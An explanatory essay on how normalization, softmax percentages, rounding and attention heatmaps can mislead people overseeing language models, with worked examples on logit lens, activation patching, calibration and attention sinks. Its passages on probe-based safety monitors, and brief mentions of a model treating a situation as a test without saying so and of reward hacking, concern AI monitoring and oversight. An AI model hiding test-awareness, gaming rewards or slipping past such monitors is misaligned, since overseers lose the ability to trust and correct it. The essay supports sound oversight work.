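# How normalization and scale make displays of AI internals mislead human overseers

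## What is displayed, how it is scaled, and how an intervention tests it

A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, changes those lists step by step, and uses the last of them to pick the next piece of text. Researchers can record the numbers at any step and display them as percentages beside candidate words, colored cells over a sentence, or a risk score that changes as the model writes. An overseer is anyone who has to judge from these displays whether a model can be trusted or must be stopped.

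An internal quantity is a number computed inside a model or derived from its internals. Few internal quantities are displayed unchanged, because they have no natural unit and there are too many of them. Software usually changes them in two steps. Normalization divides or shifts the numbers so that they fit a fixed total, range or length. Display scaling then turns the result into what a person sees, which includes rounding, cutting off extreme values and choosing colors. Both steps make the numbers easier to read but discard information that an overseer may need.

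### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar steps called layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside such models. It gives the example of "Colosseum", which is four tokens in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which every layer revises. The vector at one layer and one token position is an activation. Llama-3.1-405B has 126 layers, so a prompt of twenty tokens produces about 2,500 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

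The residual stream is the running vector at a token position. A layer takes it as input, computes something, and adds the result back. Part of that computation is attention, which lets a position draw on earlier positions in the text but not later ones. The rest happens in a block of small units called neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding its activation, a single number, times one fixed vector to the residual stream. A screen that lists only the neurons' activations therefore omits the vectors they multiply.

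After the last layer, the model computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into output probabilities, which are positive and add up to one, and the next token is chosen using these probabilities. The model does this at every position in the prompt. To write a 200-token reply, it runs 200 times.

### From a number to a color

Suppose a tool estimates how much each of three words in a loan application contributed to a model's preference for "approve" over "refuse". The whole preference is 6 logits, and the estimates for the three words are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.005 logits.

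The tool divides every value by the largest, which turns 0.004 into 0.8. Its color scale runs from white at 0 to dark red at 1, so the word with that value appears in strong red, perhaps labeled 80%. The reader sees two red words and concludes that they drove the decision. The software made no error, but after the division the display no longer shows that all three words together account for only one six-hundredth of the preference.

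Three formulas turn up again and again in such tools. For a list of numbers x, they are:

- dividing by the sum: xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)
- dividing by the maximum: xᵢ / max(x)
- min-max rescaling: (xᵢ − min(x)) / (max(x) − min(x))

Applied to the list (2, 3, 5), they give different results.

| Formula | 2 becomes | 3 becomes | 5 becomes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the sum (10) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | What share of the total is this? |
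| Divide by the maximum (5) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | How large is this next to the largest? |
| Min-max (subtract 2, divide by 3) | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | Where does this lie between the smallest and the largest? |

The value 3 becomes 0.30, 0.60 or 0.33 depending on the formula, and all three are correct. None of the formulas keeps the original size, so the lists (20, 30, 50) and (0.002, 0.003, 0.005) produce the same table. A reader could recover the original values if the screen also showed the divisor and, for min-max, the smallest value.

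Min-max rescaling loses more information than dividing by the sum or the maximum, which preserves ratios, so that 5 stays two and a half times as large as 2. Min-max sets the smallest value to zero, whatever it was. The lists (2, 3, 5) and (1002, 1003, 1005) both become (0, 0.33, 1), although the values in the second list differ by less than a third of a percent. Dividing that list by its maximum would have shown three nearly equal values. If all the values are equal, the min-max formula divides zero by zero, and the programmer has to choose the result.

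Dividing by the sum has its own weakness, because each result depends on every other value in the list. If a fourth item of 10 is added, the scaled value of the 5 drops from 0.50 to 0.25, although the 5 itself hasn't changed. Negative numbers also cause trouble, because they cancel positive ones in the total. Programmers often take absolute values first, but then the reader can't tell whether a component pushed toward an answer or away from it.

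Display scaling can distort the values further. Rounding to whole percentages turns 0.4% into 0% and 0.6% into 1%. A color scale that stops at 5 gives 5 and 500 the same shade. Colors also draw readers' attention to large values. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) studied maps that predict where people will look in a photograph. These maps do not explain a model's decisions, but they use the same kind of picture as maps meant to do so. The researchers wrote that the range and scale of the values affect how people compare maps visually. The brightest places dominate the comparison, they wrote, and small values barely affect it. They suggested printing pictures of the underlying calculation beside the maps to address this.

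### Changing the model to see what matters

A display shows what a number was during one run, but not whether it affected the output. The usual way to find out is an intervention, which means deliberately changing something and seeing what happens to the output.

Ablation tests what a component does by removing it or replacing it with a neutral value and observing how the model's output changes.

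Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run, while keeping the input and the model's weights the same. If the patched run now produces the other run's output, the replacement was enough to make the difference.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, to test how that changes the model's behavior.

Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate patching on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". At layer 20, they replaced the activation for the last piece of "Colosseum" with the activation for "Tower". The model then output "Paris", so that one activation was enough to change the answer. If the output had stayed "Rome", the relevant information would have been somewhere else. The result holds for one layer, one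 position and one pair of sentences, so researchers who want to make a general claim repeat the test across many of each.

The same activation also shows that a display can suggest a different result from the one an intervention gives. PatchLens uses a method called the logit lens to translate each activation into the words closest to it, but shows only the top word in the cell. For the "Tower" activation, the top word was "France", and "Paris" came third. Someone who read only the cell might have expected the patched run to output "France".

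An intervention contradicts a display when a reader uses the display to predict what a change would do, and the change does something else. The comparison is fair only if the display and the intervention concern the same input and output, and if the experimenter states what replaced the original value, because deleting an activation can have a different effect from swapping it for another. Many displays, such as heatmaps of activation sizes, were never meant to predict the effect of a change, so any such prediction is the reader's own inference.

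### Three ways to misread a correct display

**A value looks more exact than it is.** An interpretability researcher's post on the forum LessWrong, *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, reports on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. One set of probes predicted whether an AI agent needed to use a tool, and was right 75.3% of the time on one open model and 71.4% on another. Suppose the screen shows such a probe's output for a single case as 0.8731. The four digits correctly record the calculation, but they don't show how often a score near 0.87 is right, and across all cases the probe is wrong about once in four.

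**A component can look negligible even though removing it changes the output.** Suppose three components contribute +30, −31 and +2 to the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "refuse". The total is +1, so the model approves. A display of each component's share, ignoring signs, would give the last one 2/63, or about 3%. Removing it would lower the total to −1 if the other contributions stayed the same, and the model would refuse.

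Experts have argued about whether the choice of scale hid a problem in their own results. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that rewrites an activation as a combination of simpler patterns. Researchers test it by putting the rewritten activation back into the model and measuring the loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time typically degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this partly because papers reported the loss on a linear scale. A linear axis shows a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 as the same size as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse.

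A reply in that thread objected to a common normalized score, "loss recovered", which is in effect min-max rescaling between the intact model and a model with the activation set to zero. Zeroing an activation can do enormous damage, which makes the autoencoder's harm look small by comparison. If the loss is 1.5 intact, 2.0 with the autoencoder and 11.5 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 9.5 of the 10 points that zeroing adds and scores 95%. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed with the concern but pointed out that converting losses into computing power is hard to do well, and said he used the plain change in loss, which keeps the original unit.

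**A component looks important, though changing it does little.** In the loan application example, deleting the reddest word would lower the model's preference from 6 logits to 5.995, and the model would still approve the application.

In all of these cases the arithmetic is right, but the reader draws the wrong conclusion. A display that is itself wrong needs a different remedy. When Lincroft and colleagues tried out an early version of PatchLens on ten students, prompts ending in a stray space produced misleading output, and two of the students lost confidence in the tool. The developers fixed that bug in the code. A bug fix would not help the reader of the loan application, who needs the original size of the values or the result of an intervention.

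### Who looks at internal quantities now

Researchers are still the main audience, though their tools have become easier to access. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) released an improved method for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers and an interactive demo that anyone can open in a browser.

Auditors use internal readings before a model is released. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a system that translates activations into sentences, because raw lists of numbers are hard for people to interpret. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The system's training does not directly reward faithful translations, and the team checked the findings with other methods.

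The fastest-growing use is probably monitoring. Probes began as a way to find out what information a model's activations contain, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, and have since become safety monitors. The standard method, described by Tillman and Mossing (2025) in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, is to collect labeled examples and train a logistic regression on the activations of one layer. A logistic regression produces a number between 0 and 1, so the score has a fixed range before anyone designs a display for it. Because the probe reuses the model's own computation, it can score every token as the model writes, which *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents as its advantage over using a second language model to check the text.

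People see very little of this stream. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, mentions that one Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. For the staff at the end of such a chain, scaling matters both when someone chooses the score that triggers an alert and when a person opens the case and has to decide what the score means.

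In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic is increasingly interested in these readings because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading the text may catch less. Lindsey considers it more urgent, as a result, to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) is cautious about monitoring techniques in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) states that monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review, but that the limits of many techniques remain poorly understood.

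Ordinary users have the least access. A company that rents a closed model can see its output and logs but generally not its activations, so it has to trust the provider to monitor them. Anyone can inspect the activations of an open model, including people with no training in reading displays of them. Of thirteen philosophy graduate students whom Lincroft and colleagues introduced to the logit lens, ten described themselves as slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps. Researchers know from practice how much a result from such a method can show, but the students had only the display, which does not show the method's limits.

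## What a softmax percentage leaves out

The percentage next to a candidate word is probably the number from a language model that people see most often. It comes from the softmax function, which takes the logits z₁ to z_K, one for each of K options, and computes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and T is the temperature, a positive number that a developer or user sets. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes two main uses for temperature. Developers fit it to correct a model's probabilities, and users of language models adjust it by hand to make the text more or less varied. Raising the temperature brings the probabilities closer together and lowering it concentrates them on the top option, but neither changes the order of the options. If two options have logits of 5 and 0, the first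 gets 99.3% at T = 1, 92.4% at T = 2 and 99.995% at T = 0.5. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the screen also shows the temperature. The examples below use T = 1.

### Equal changes in logits, unequal changes in percent

Softmax percentages depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same constant c to every logit leaves them unchanged. Since exp(z + c) equals exp(z) × exp(c), the factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels. The logits (5, 0) and (105, 100) both give the first option 99.3%.

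With two options, A and B, the softmax formula simplifies to p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where p is the probability of A and d is the logit difference, A's logit minus B's.

| Logit difference | Probability of A | In whole percent | Odds, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% | 100% | 22,026 to 1 |
| 5 | 99.33% | 99% | 148 to 1 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| −5 | 0.67% | 1% | 1 to 148 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0% | 1 to 22,026 |

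Each row is 5 logits below the one above it, and each step divides the odds by the same factor, 148. But the percentage falls by less than one point when the logit difference drops from 10 to 5, and by 49 points when it drops from 5 to 0. The slope of the curve is p × (1 − p), which is 25 percentage points per logit at 50% but only 0.7 at 99.3%. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) similarly warn researchers that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

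Whether the small step at the top matters depends on what B is. Suppose A is "ask for permission" and B is "delete the files". At a difference of 10, the model picks deletion about once in 22,000 decisions, and at 5 about once in 149. Over a million decisions, deletions rise from roughly 45 to 6,700, while an overseer sees the rounded percentage for A fall from 100% to 99%.

Rounding also hides large relative changes near 0%. If the display tracks the dangerous option instead, the step from −10 to −5 moves it from 0% to 1%. The earlier step from −15 to −10 also makes the option about 148 times as likely, but the displayed percentage would not change, even with two decimals.

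Rounding and a linear axis hide these steps, and a designer can change both. Softmax permanently removes only a constant added to every logit, which never affected the output. The logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's is exactly the logit difference, so anyone with the unrounded probabilities can recover it. Mattei and Loureiro show that changing the temperature works as well from the log-probabilities as from the logits.

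The same answer can be spelled in several ways, and "Paris", "paris" and " Paris" with a leading space may all be different tokens, each with its own share of the 100%. A screen that lists single tokens may therefore show 40% for an answer that the model gives 90% of the time. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how likely a model was to answer with a particular word by adding up the probabilities of all its spellings, after multiplying each by the chance that the word ended there, so that "Parisian" did not count as "Paris".

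### Why decimals do not imply calibration

A percentage from the last layer is, by definition, the chance that the software will pick that token next, if the software samples at the temperature used to compute the percentage and applies no further filtering. People also read it as the chance that the answer is right, but it is only an estimate of that, however many decimals it has.

Some of the decimals can change when the same prompt is run again. Rana processed the same 250 prompts in different batches, using a 16-bit number format, and compared the probabilities of the next token. They differed by a median of 0.3 percentage points, and in one case by 18. For a typical prompt, the first decimal of the percentage was therefore unstable.

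A perfectly repeatable number can still be badly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration by example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If a model makes 60 predictions at an average confidence of 90% and gets 45 right, its accuracy is 75% and that bin's gap is 15 points. If it makes another 40 at an average confidence of 60% and gets 24 right, that bin's gap is zero. The first bin holds 60% of the predictions, so the overall error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

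Guo and colleagues found a calibration error of 16.5 points in a 110-layer image classifier that sorted pictures into 100 classes. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by making it more confident, and that this extra confidence does not carry over to new pictures. They corrected the error by fitting one number, the temperature, on examples held back from training. This reduced the error to 1.3 points without changing any prediction. Both sets of percentages came from the same logits, ranked the classes in the same order and had the same number of decimals, so an overseer could tell which set to believe only by comparing them with the true labels.

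Language models start out better calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers that meant the same, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, base models, which have only had their initial training on text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. The researchers attribute this to the initial training, which penalizes miscalibration. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence reduces its loss, and training should make such an easy improvement.

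Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often uses objectives without this property. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the base version and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on people's preferences between answers. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, sometimes by making models underconfident. When base models reasoned before answering school mathematics questions, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples.

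In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how post-training affected six open models. They used a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects and read the probabilities of answers A to D directly from the logits.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, assistant | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, assistant |
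|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated. Their calibration error rose by 16 points on average, about 13 from post-training itself and about 3 from the chat format. In another experiment, the researchers asked the models whether a given answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". That probability was 16 points higher on average when the chat format presented the answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user.

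Part of the cause may be how developers score models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for a high score rewards confident guessing. Further training can reverse the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained an assistant model to imitate correct examples after it had been through reinforcement learning, which lowered its average calibration error to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and preference training on the same data did not fix the underlying problem. An overseer who reads "97%" from an assistant therefore needs a calibration measurement for that model, with that prompt format and that kind of question.

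### The logit lens and the invisible early layers

Softmax percentages also appear in displays of a model's middle layers, through the logit lens. A model normally applies its output step only to the last activation, but the logit lens applies it to earlier ones. It takes the residual stream after some layer, applies the final layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard size, and computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns these logits into percentages. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve for any chosen token, which people tend to read as a record of how the model arrived at its prediction.

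Rana used such curves to study why models disobey negative instructions. Rana gave 2,500 questions with one-word answers to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, asking each question once in plain form and once with an instruction not to use the expected word. The model broke the instruction in 5% of samples when it had been unlikely to answer the plain question with that word, and in 44% when the word had been its near-certain answer.

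Through layer 21, the logit lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero in every condition, and the curves for obedient and disobedient cases overlapped. The curves separated in layers 22 to 27. Among questions where the word was the near-certain answer, its final probability was 86% when the model disobeyed and 22% when it obeyed. Rana concluded that up to layer 21 the model had not yet "decided" on any token and the forbidden word was not active.

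The curves cannot support that conclusion, because a linear probability axis hides large logit changes when probabilities are near zero. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens with equal logits, each token has a probability of 0.0007%. Raising one token's logit by 5, which would take one of two equally likely options from 50% to 99.3%, brings its probability to only 0.1%. On an axis from 0 to 1, its line would still look flat at the bottom. A plot of logit differences might show that the curves separate earlier, or that they really do coincide.

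The logit lens also works poorly on early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that an early activation is not yet in the format that the output step expects, so the lens often returns gibberish. A later method, the tuned lens, trains a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output, and it often finds facts in much earlier layers than the logit lens does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced the method, also found that the logit lens consistently gives some words more probability than the final layer does. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), the logit lens's top guesses in early layers were mostly words outside the thousand most frequent, while the tuned lens's were mostly very common words. Because the two methods disagree this much about the same activations, at least one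 of them must be misrepresenting what the model is about to say.

Rana's interventions are better evidence. For 250 of the questions, Rana ran the version with the instruction but replaced the residual stream after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, with the one from the plain version. In the disobedient cases, the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely. Making the replacement at any layer from 20 to 23 undid that, lowering the word's final probability by 0.05 to 0.14. The lens still showed almost nothing at layers 20 and 21, even though the activation there already held something that affected the answer.

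These effects are large relative to the most that such a replacement could be expected to produce. Replacing the residual stream after layer 27 substitutes the finished output of the plain run, so its effect equals the whole gap between the two runs. In the disobedient cases, the effects at layers 26 and 27 were 0.11 to 0.14, no larger than the biggest effect in layers 20 to 23. In the obedient cases, by contrast, the replacement raised the word's probability by at most 0.06 in layers 20 to 23 and by 0.38 at layer 27. Rana's broader claim that successful suppression happens late is therefore better supported than the claim that nothing was decided before layer 22.

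Replacements in layers 0 to 17 changed the probability by less than 0.01, which shows that the answer position did not yet carry the instruction's effect. This does not establish that the model was undecided in those layers, because Rana changed only that one position. Later layers could still read the instruction's words from earlier positions, as Rana acknowledges, and the experiment did not test what the rest of the model had already computed.

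A mistake in the lens can also go unnoticed, because softmax produces plausible percentages from any input. The first version of Rana's paper applied the final normalization twice at the last layer. The corrected version checks, for every prompt, that the lens at the last layer reproduces the model's actual output. Any tool that displays a logit lens could run the same check.

### When the third-ranked word is the one that counts

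In the PatchLens example from the previous section, the layer-20 activation for "Tower" ranked "Paris" only third, yet it changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris". A ranking like this doesn't show how far apart the words' probabilities are. The third word's probability could be just below the first's or a thousand times smaller.

The lens could not predict this result for a more basic reason. The output step at the end of the sentence reads only the residual stream at the last position. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains that information held at a token's position affects the logits at later positions only through later layers, where attention carries it forward. The lens skips those layers. A percentage for "Paris" at the "Tower" position describes what the model would output right after "Tower" if it stopped at layer 20, and the actual next word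 there is "is". Lincroft and colleagues note more generally that information the model uses later may not appear among the top words at all.

The third-ranked "Paris" may still not have caused the change. The patch moved the entire activation, which may also encode France, the tower itself and the fact that it is a landmark. Later layers could have derived the city from the tower's identity, without using whatever the lens read as "Paris". To test whether the "Paris" part of the activation was responsible, a researcher would have to move that part alone, then everything except that part, and compare the outputs.

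### Probability or logit difference

Researchers who patch activations also have to choose a scale for the result, and softmax can distort their conclusions just as it distorts a display. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the choice matters in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL, an older open model, 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They ran the model on a corrupted prompt with a different subject, restored activations from the original run, and measured how far the right answer recovered. They did this for the subject's last token and for its middle tokens.

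Restoring the last token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring the middle ones when measured in probability, but 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. Corrupting the prompt with random noise instead of replacing the subject gave ratios of 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the choice of scale determined even which tokens appeared to matter more.

In a second experiment, measuring probability failed to detect a component that affects the output. The smaller GPT-2 model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified two attention heads, units within a layer that each do part of its attention, that make the right name less likely. Restoring either head in a corrupted run should therefore lower the probability of "Mary". But that probability averaged only 0.03 in the corrupted runs,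 so it could fall by 0.03 at most. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which here meant a fall of about 0.027. Restoring one of the two heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so that head went undetected. When a stronger corruption left the right name at 0.0005, neither head could be detected using probability, but both could still be detected using the logit difference, which has no lower limit.

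Heimersheim and Nanda explain that logits suit this kind of work because the residual stream is a running sum, so the logit difference is close to a sum of the components' contributions, apart from the effect of layer normalization. A head that always adds 1 logit in favor of "Mary" scores 1 whatever the total is. If measured in probability, its score would also depend on what the other components contributed.

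Counting how often a patch flips the answer loses even more information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) used the same kind of sentence and reported an average logit difference of about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. A patch that cut this difference to 0.5 in every sentence would lower the odds to 1.6 to 1 without flipping any answers. The preferred measure in that paper was also based on the logit difference.

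A serious objection is that users experience what a model does, and probabilities describe that directly. If an intervention reduces a logit difference from 20 to 15, no user will notice. Raw logits look even worse as a measure because they contain an arbitrary offset, so adding 1 to all of them doesn't change the model's behavior. Rana's paper reports that one block in the last layer added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word in disobedient cases and 9.7 in obedient ones. Without knowing what the block added to the competing words, a reader can't tell how much it favored the forbidden word in either case.

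The logit difference avoids the offset, since a constant added to both logits disappears in the subtraction. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) instead deal with the offset by subtracting the vocabulary's average from the direction they use to score a word. The logit difference also describes behavior, because it equals the logarithm of the odds between two outputs. It spaces values near 0% and 100% more widely than a percentage does, which is useful when the rare output is the dangerous one.

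The logit difference can also mislead, because someone has to choose the two answers to compare, and both may be unlikely. If a model refuses to answer 99% of the time, gives A 0.2% of the time and B 0.001%, the logit difference between A and B is 5.3, which looks like a strong preference for something the model almost never does. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can also improve the logit difference just by damaging the model, since damage makes all the outputs more equal and so lowers a wrong answer that had been on top. They recommend checking the two answers separately, and they accept accuracy as a reasonable measure for confirming a finding, because people ultimately care whether the model gets the question right.

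An overseer who wants to estimate how often a model will do something needs the probability, and "1 in 22,000" and "1 in 149" are easier to compare than 99.995% and 99.33%. An overseer who wants to know whether a component or an instruction is shifting the model toward a dangerous output that is still rare will see the shift sooner in the logit difference, provided that the screen also gives the probabilities of both options.

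## Attention weights as shares that must add up to one

Each attention head in a language model also uses softmax to set how much it draws from each position in the text. Researchers often display these attention weights as a heatmap over the words. The weights in each row are shares of a fixed total, and the head's output also depends on a second factor that the heatmap leaves out. A dark cell therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied on that word, though people tend to read it that way.

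### A weighted sum of vectors

At every token position, a head computes three vectors from the current activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the keys at positions 1 to i, which gives each of those positions a score. Softmax converts the scores into weights, and the head adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + … + αᵢᵢ f(xᵢ)

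Here yᵢ is what the head adds to the residual stream at position i, αᵢⱼ is the weight on position j, and f(xⱼ) is the value vector at position j, converted to the residual stream's format.

The weights add up to one whether or not the text contains anything the head can use. If a head compares four tokens and they all get the same score, each gets a weight of 25%, whether that score is −8 or +8. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the heatmap looks the same in both cases.

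The weights also depend on the text's length. Suppose one token scores 5 and every other token scores 0. Its weight is 94% in a text of 10 tokens, 13% in a text of 1,000 and 0.15% in a text of 100,000. The head does take less from that token in the longer texts, but the match is as good as before, and the token still has 148 times the weight of any other. On a color scale from 0 to 1, its cell would fade to white as the text got longer, while a tool that divides each row by its maximum would show it in the darkest color at all three lengths. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, proved that when scores stay within a fixed range, every weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the text. They also tested GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace*. By their distance measure, the highest-weighted tokens were no better separated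 from the rest than a random selection once they made up more than about 6% of the text.

The heatmap shows the attention weights but not the lengths of the value vectors they multiply. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the second a vector of length 0.5. The token with the faint cell therefore contributes more than five times as much as the token with the dark one.

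In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how often this matters by running 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an older model that fills in missing words and has 144 heads. Within a head, the length of the value vectors typically varied by about 22% around its average. In the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. A 22% difference could not reverse the ranking in a heatmap that shows 90% against 10%, so my example above is extreme for most pairs of words.

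The exceptions are the tokens that get the most weight. BERT's heads put large weights on commas, periods and the separator token that ends each passage. For the separator, Kobayashi's team found a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the cancellation explains why Clark and others had earlier seen almost no effect on BERT's predictions when they changed the weights on the separator. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their weights were no smaller, so a heatmap would not show that BERT discounts them.

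The researchers used a translation model's attention to work out which German word each English word came from, and compared the result with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using weights alone and 25.0% using weight times length. Weight times length measures how much a head writes to the residual stream, but later layers may not use what it writes, or another head may cancel it.

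### Attention sinks

In most current language models, one token near the start of the text receives much of the weight in nearly every head. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) named such tokens attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large weight but contributes little, so a high weight alone does not make a token a sink.

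In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of the weight on average. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold, as did 77% in GPT2-XL. The figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91% on text made of random tokens, so the sink did not depend on what the first token meant. In that model, the first token's value vectors were also much shorter than those of other tokens.

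An attention sink makes a heatmap hard to design. If the sink takes 95% of a row, the other cells share 5% and all look white. A designer could hide the sink and rescale the other cells to total 100%, but then a head that contributes almost nothing would appear to attend strongly to particular words.

Removing a model's sinks can badly damage its predictions. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book with attention limited to the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was 5,158. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content made little difference. The effect was smaller in other models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9 without the opening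 tokens.

Because of normalization, the effect of removing a token depends on how it is removed. In the example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, setting the first token's value vector to zero removes a contribution of length 0.09. Deleting the token also removes its score from the softmax, so the second token's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution grows from 0.5 to 5. An overseer could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions from these two ablations about whether the dark cell matters.

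Gu and colleagues traced the cause of attention sinks by training small models with altered attention. In one, they gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a value vector fixed at zero, so the weight on that slot contributed nothing. The slot became the sink in 73% of heads, the first token stopped being one, and the model predicted text as well as before. In another model, they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Sinks almost disappeared but came back when the researchers divided the sigmoid values by their sum.

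*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model must have an attention sink to solve some tasks. One such task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. Where there is no trigger, the weights still add up to one, so they have to fall on a value vector close to zero. Ordinary tokens cannot have such vectors, because the head must be able to average their contents when the trigger appears. That leaves the first token, which has no content in this task. A single-layer model that solves the task almost perfectly must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a solution without a sink,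 using attention that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't normalize.

The task is artificial, but real heads can behave similarly. Ran-Milo cites one in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise puts its weight on the start-of-text marker. For such a head, a dark first column usually means the head is inactive.

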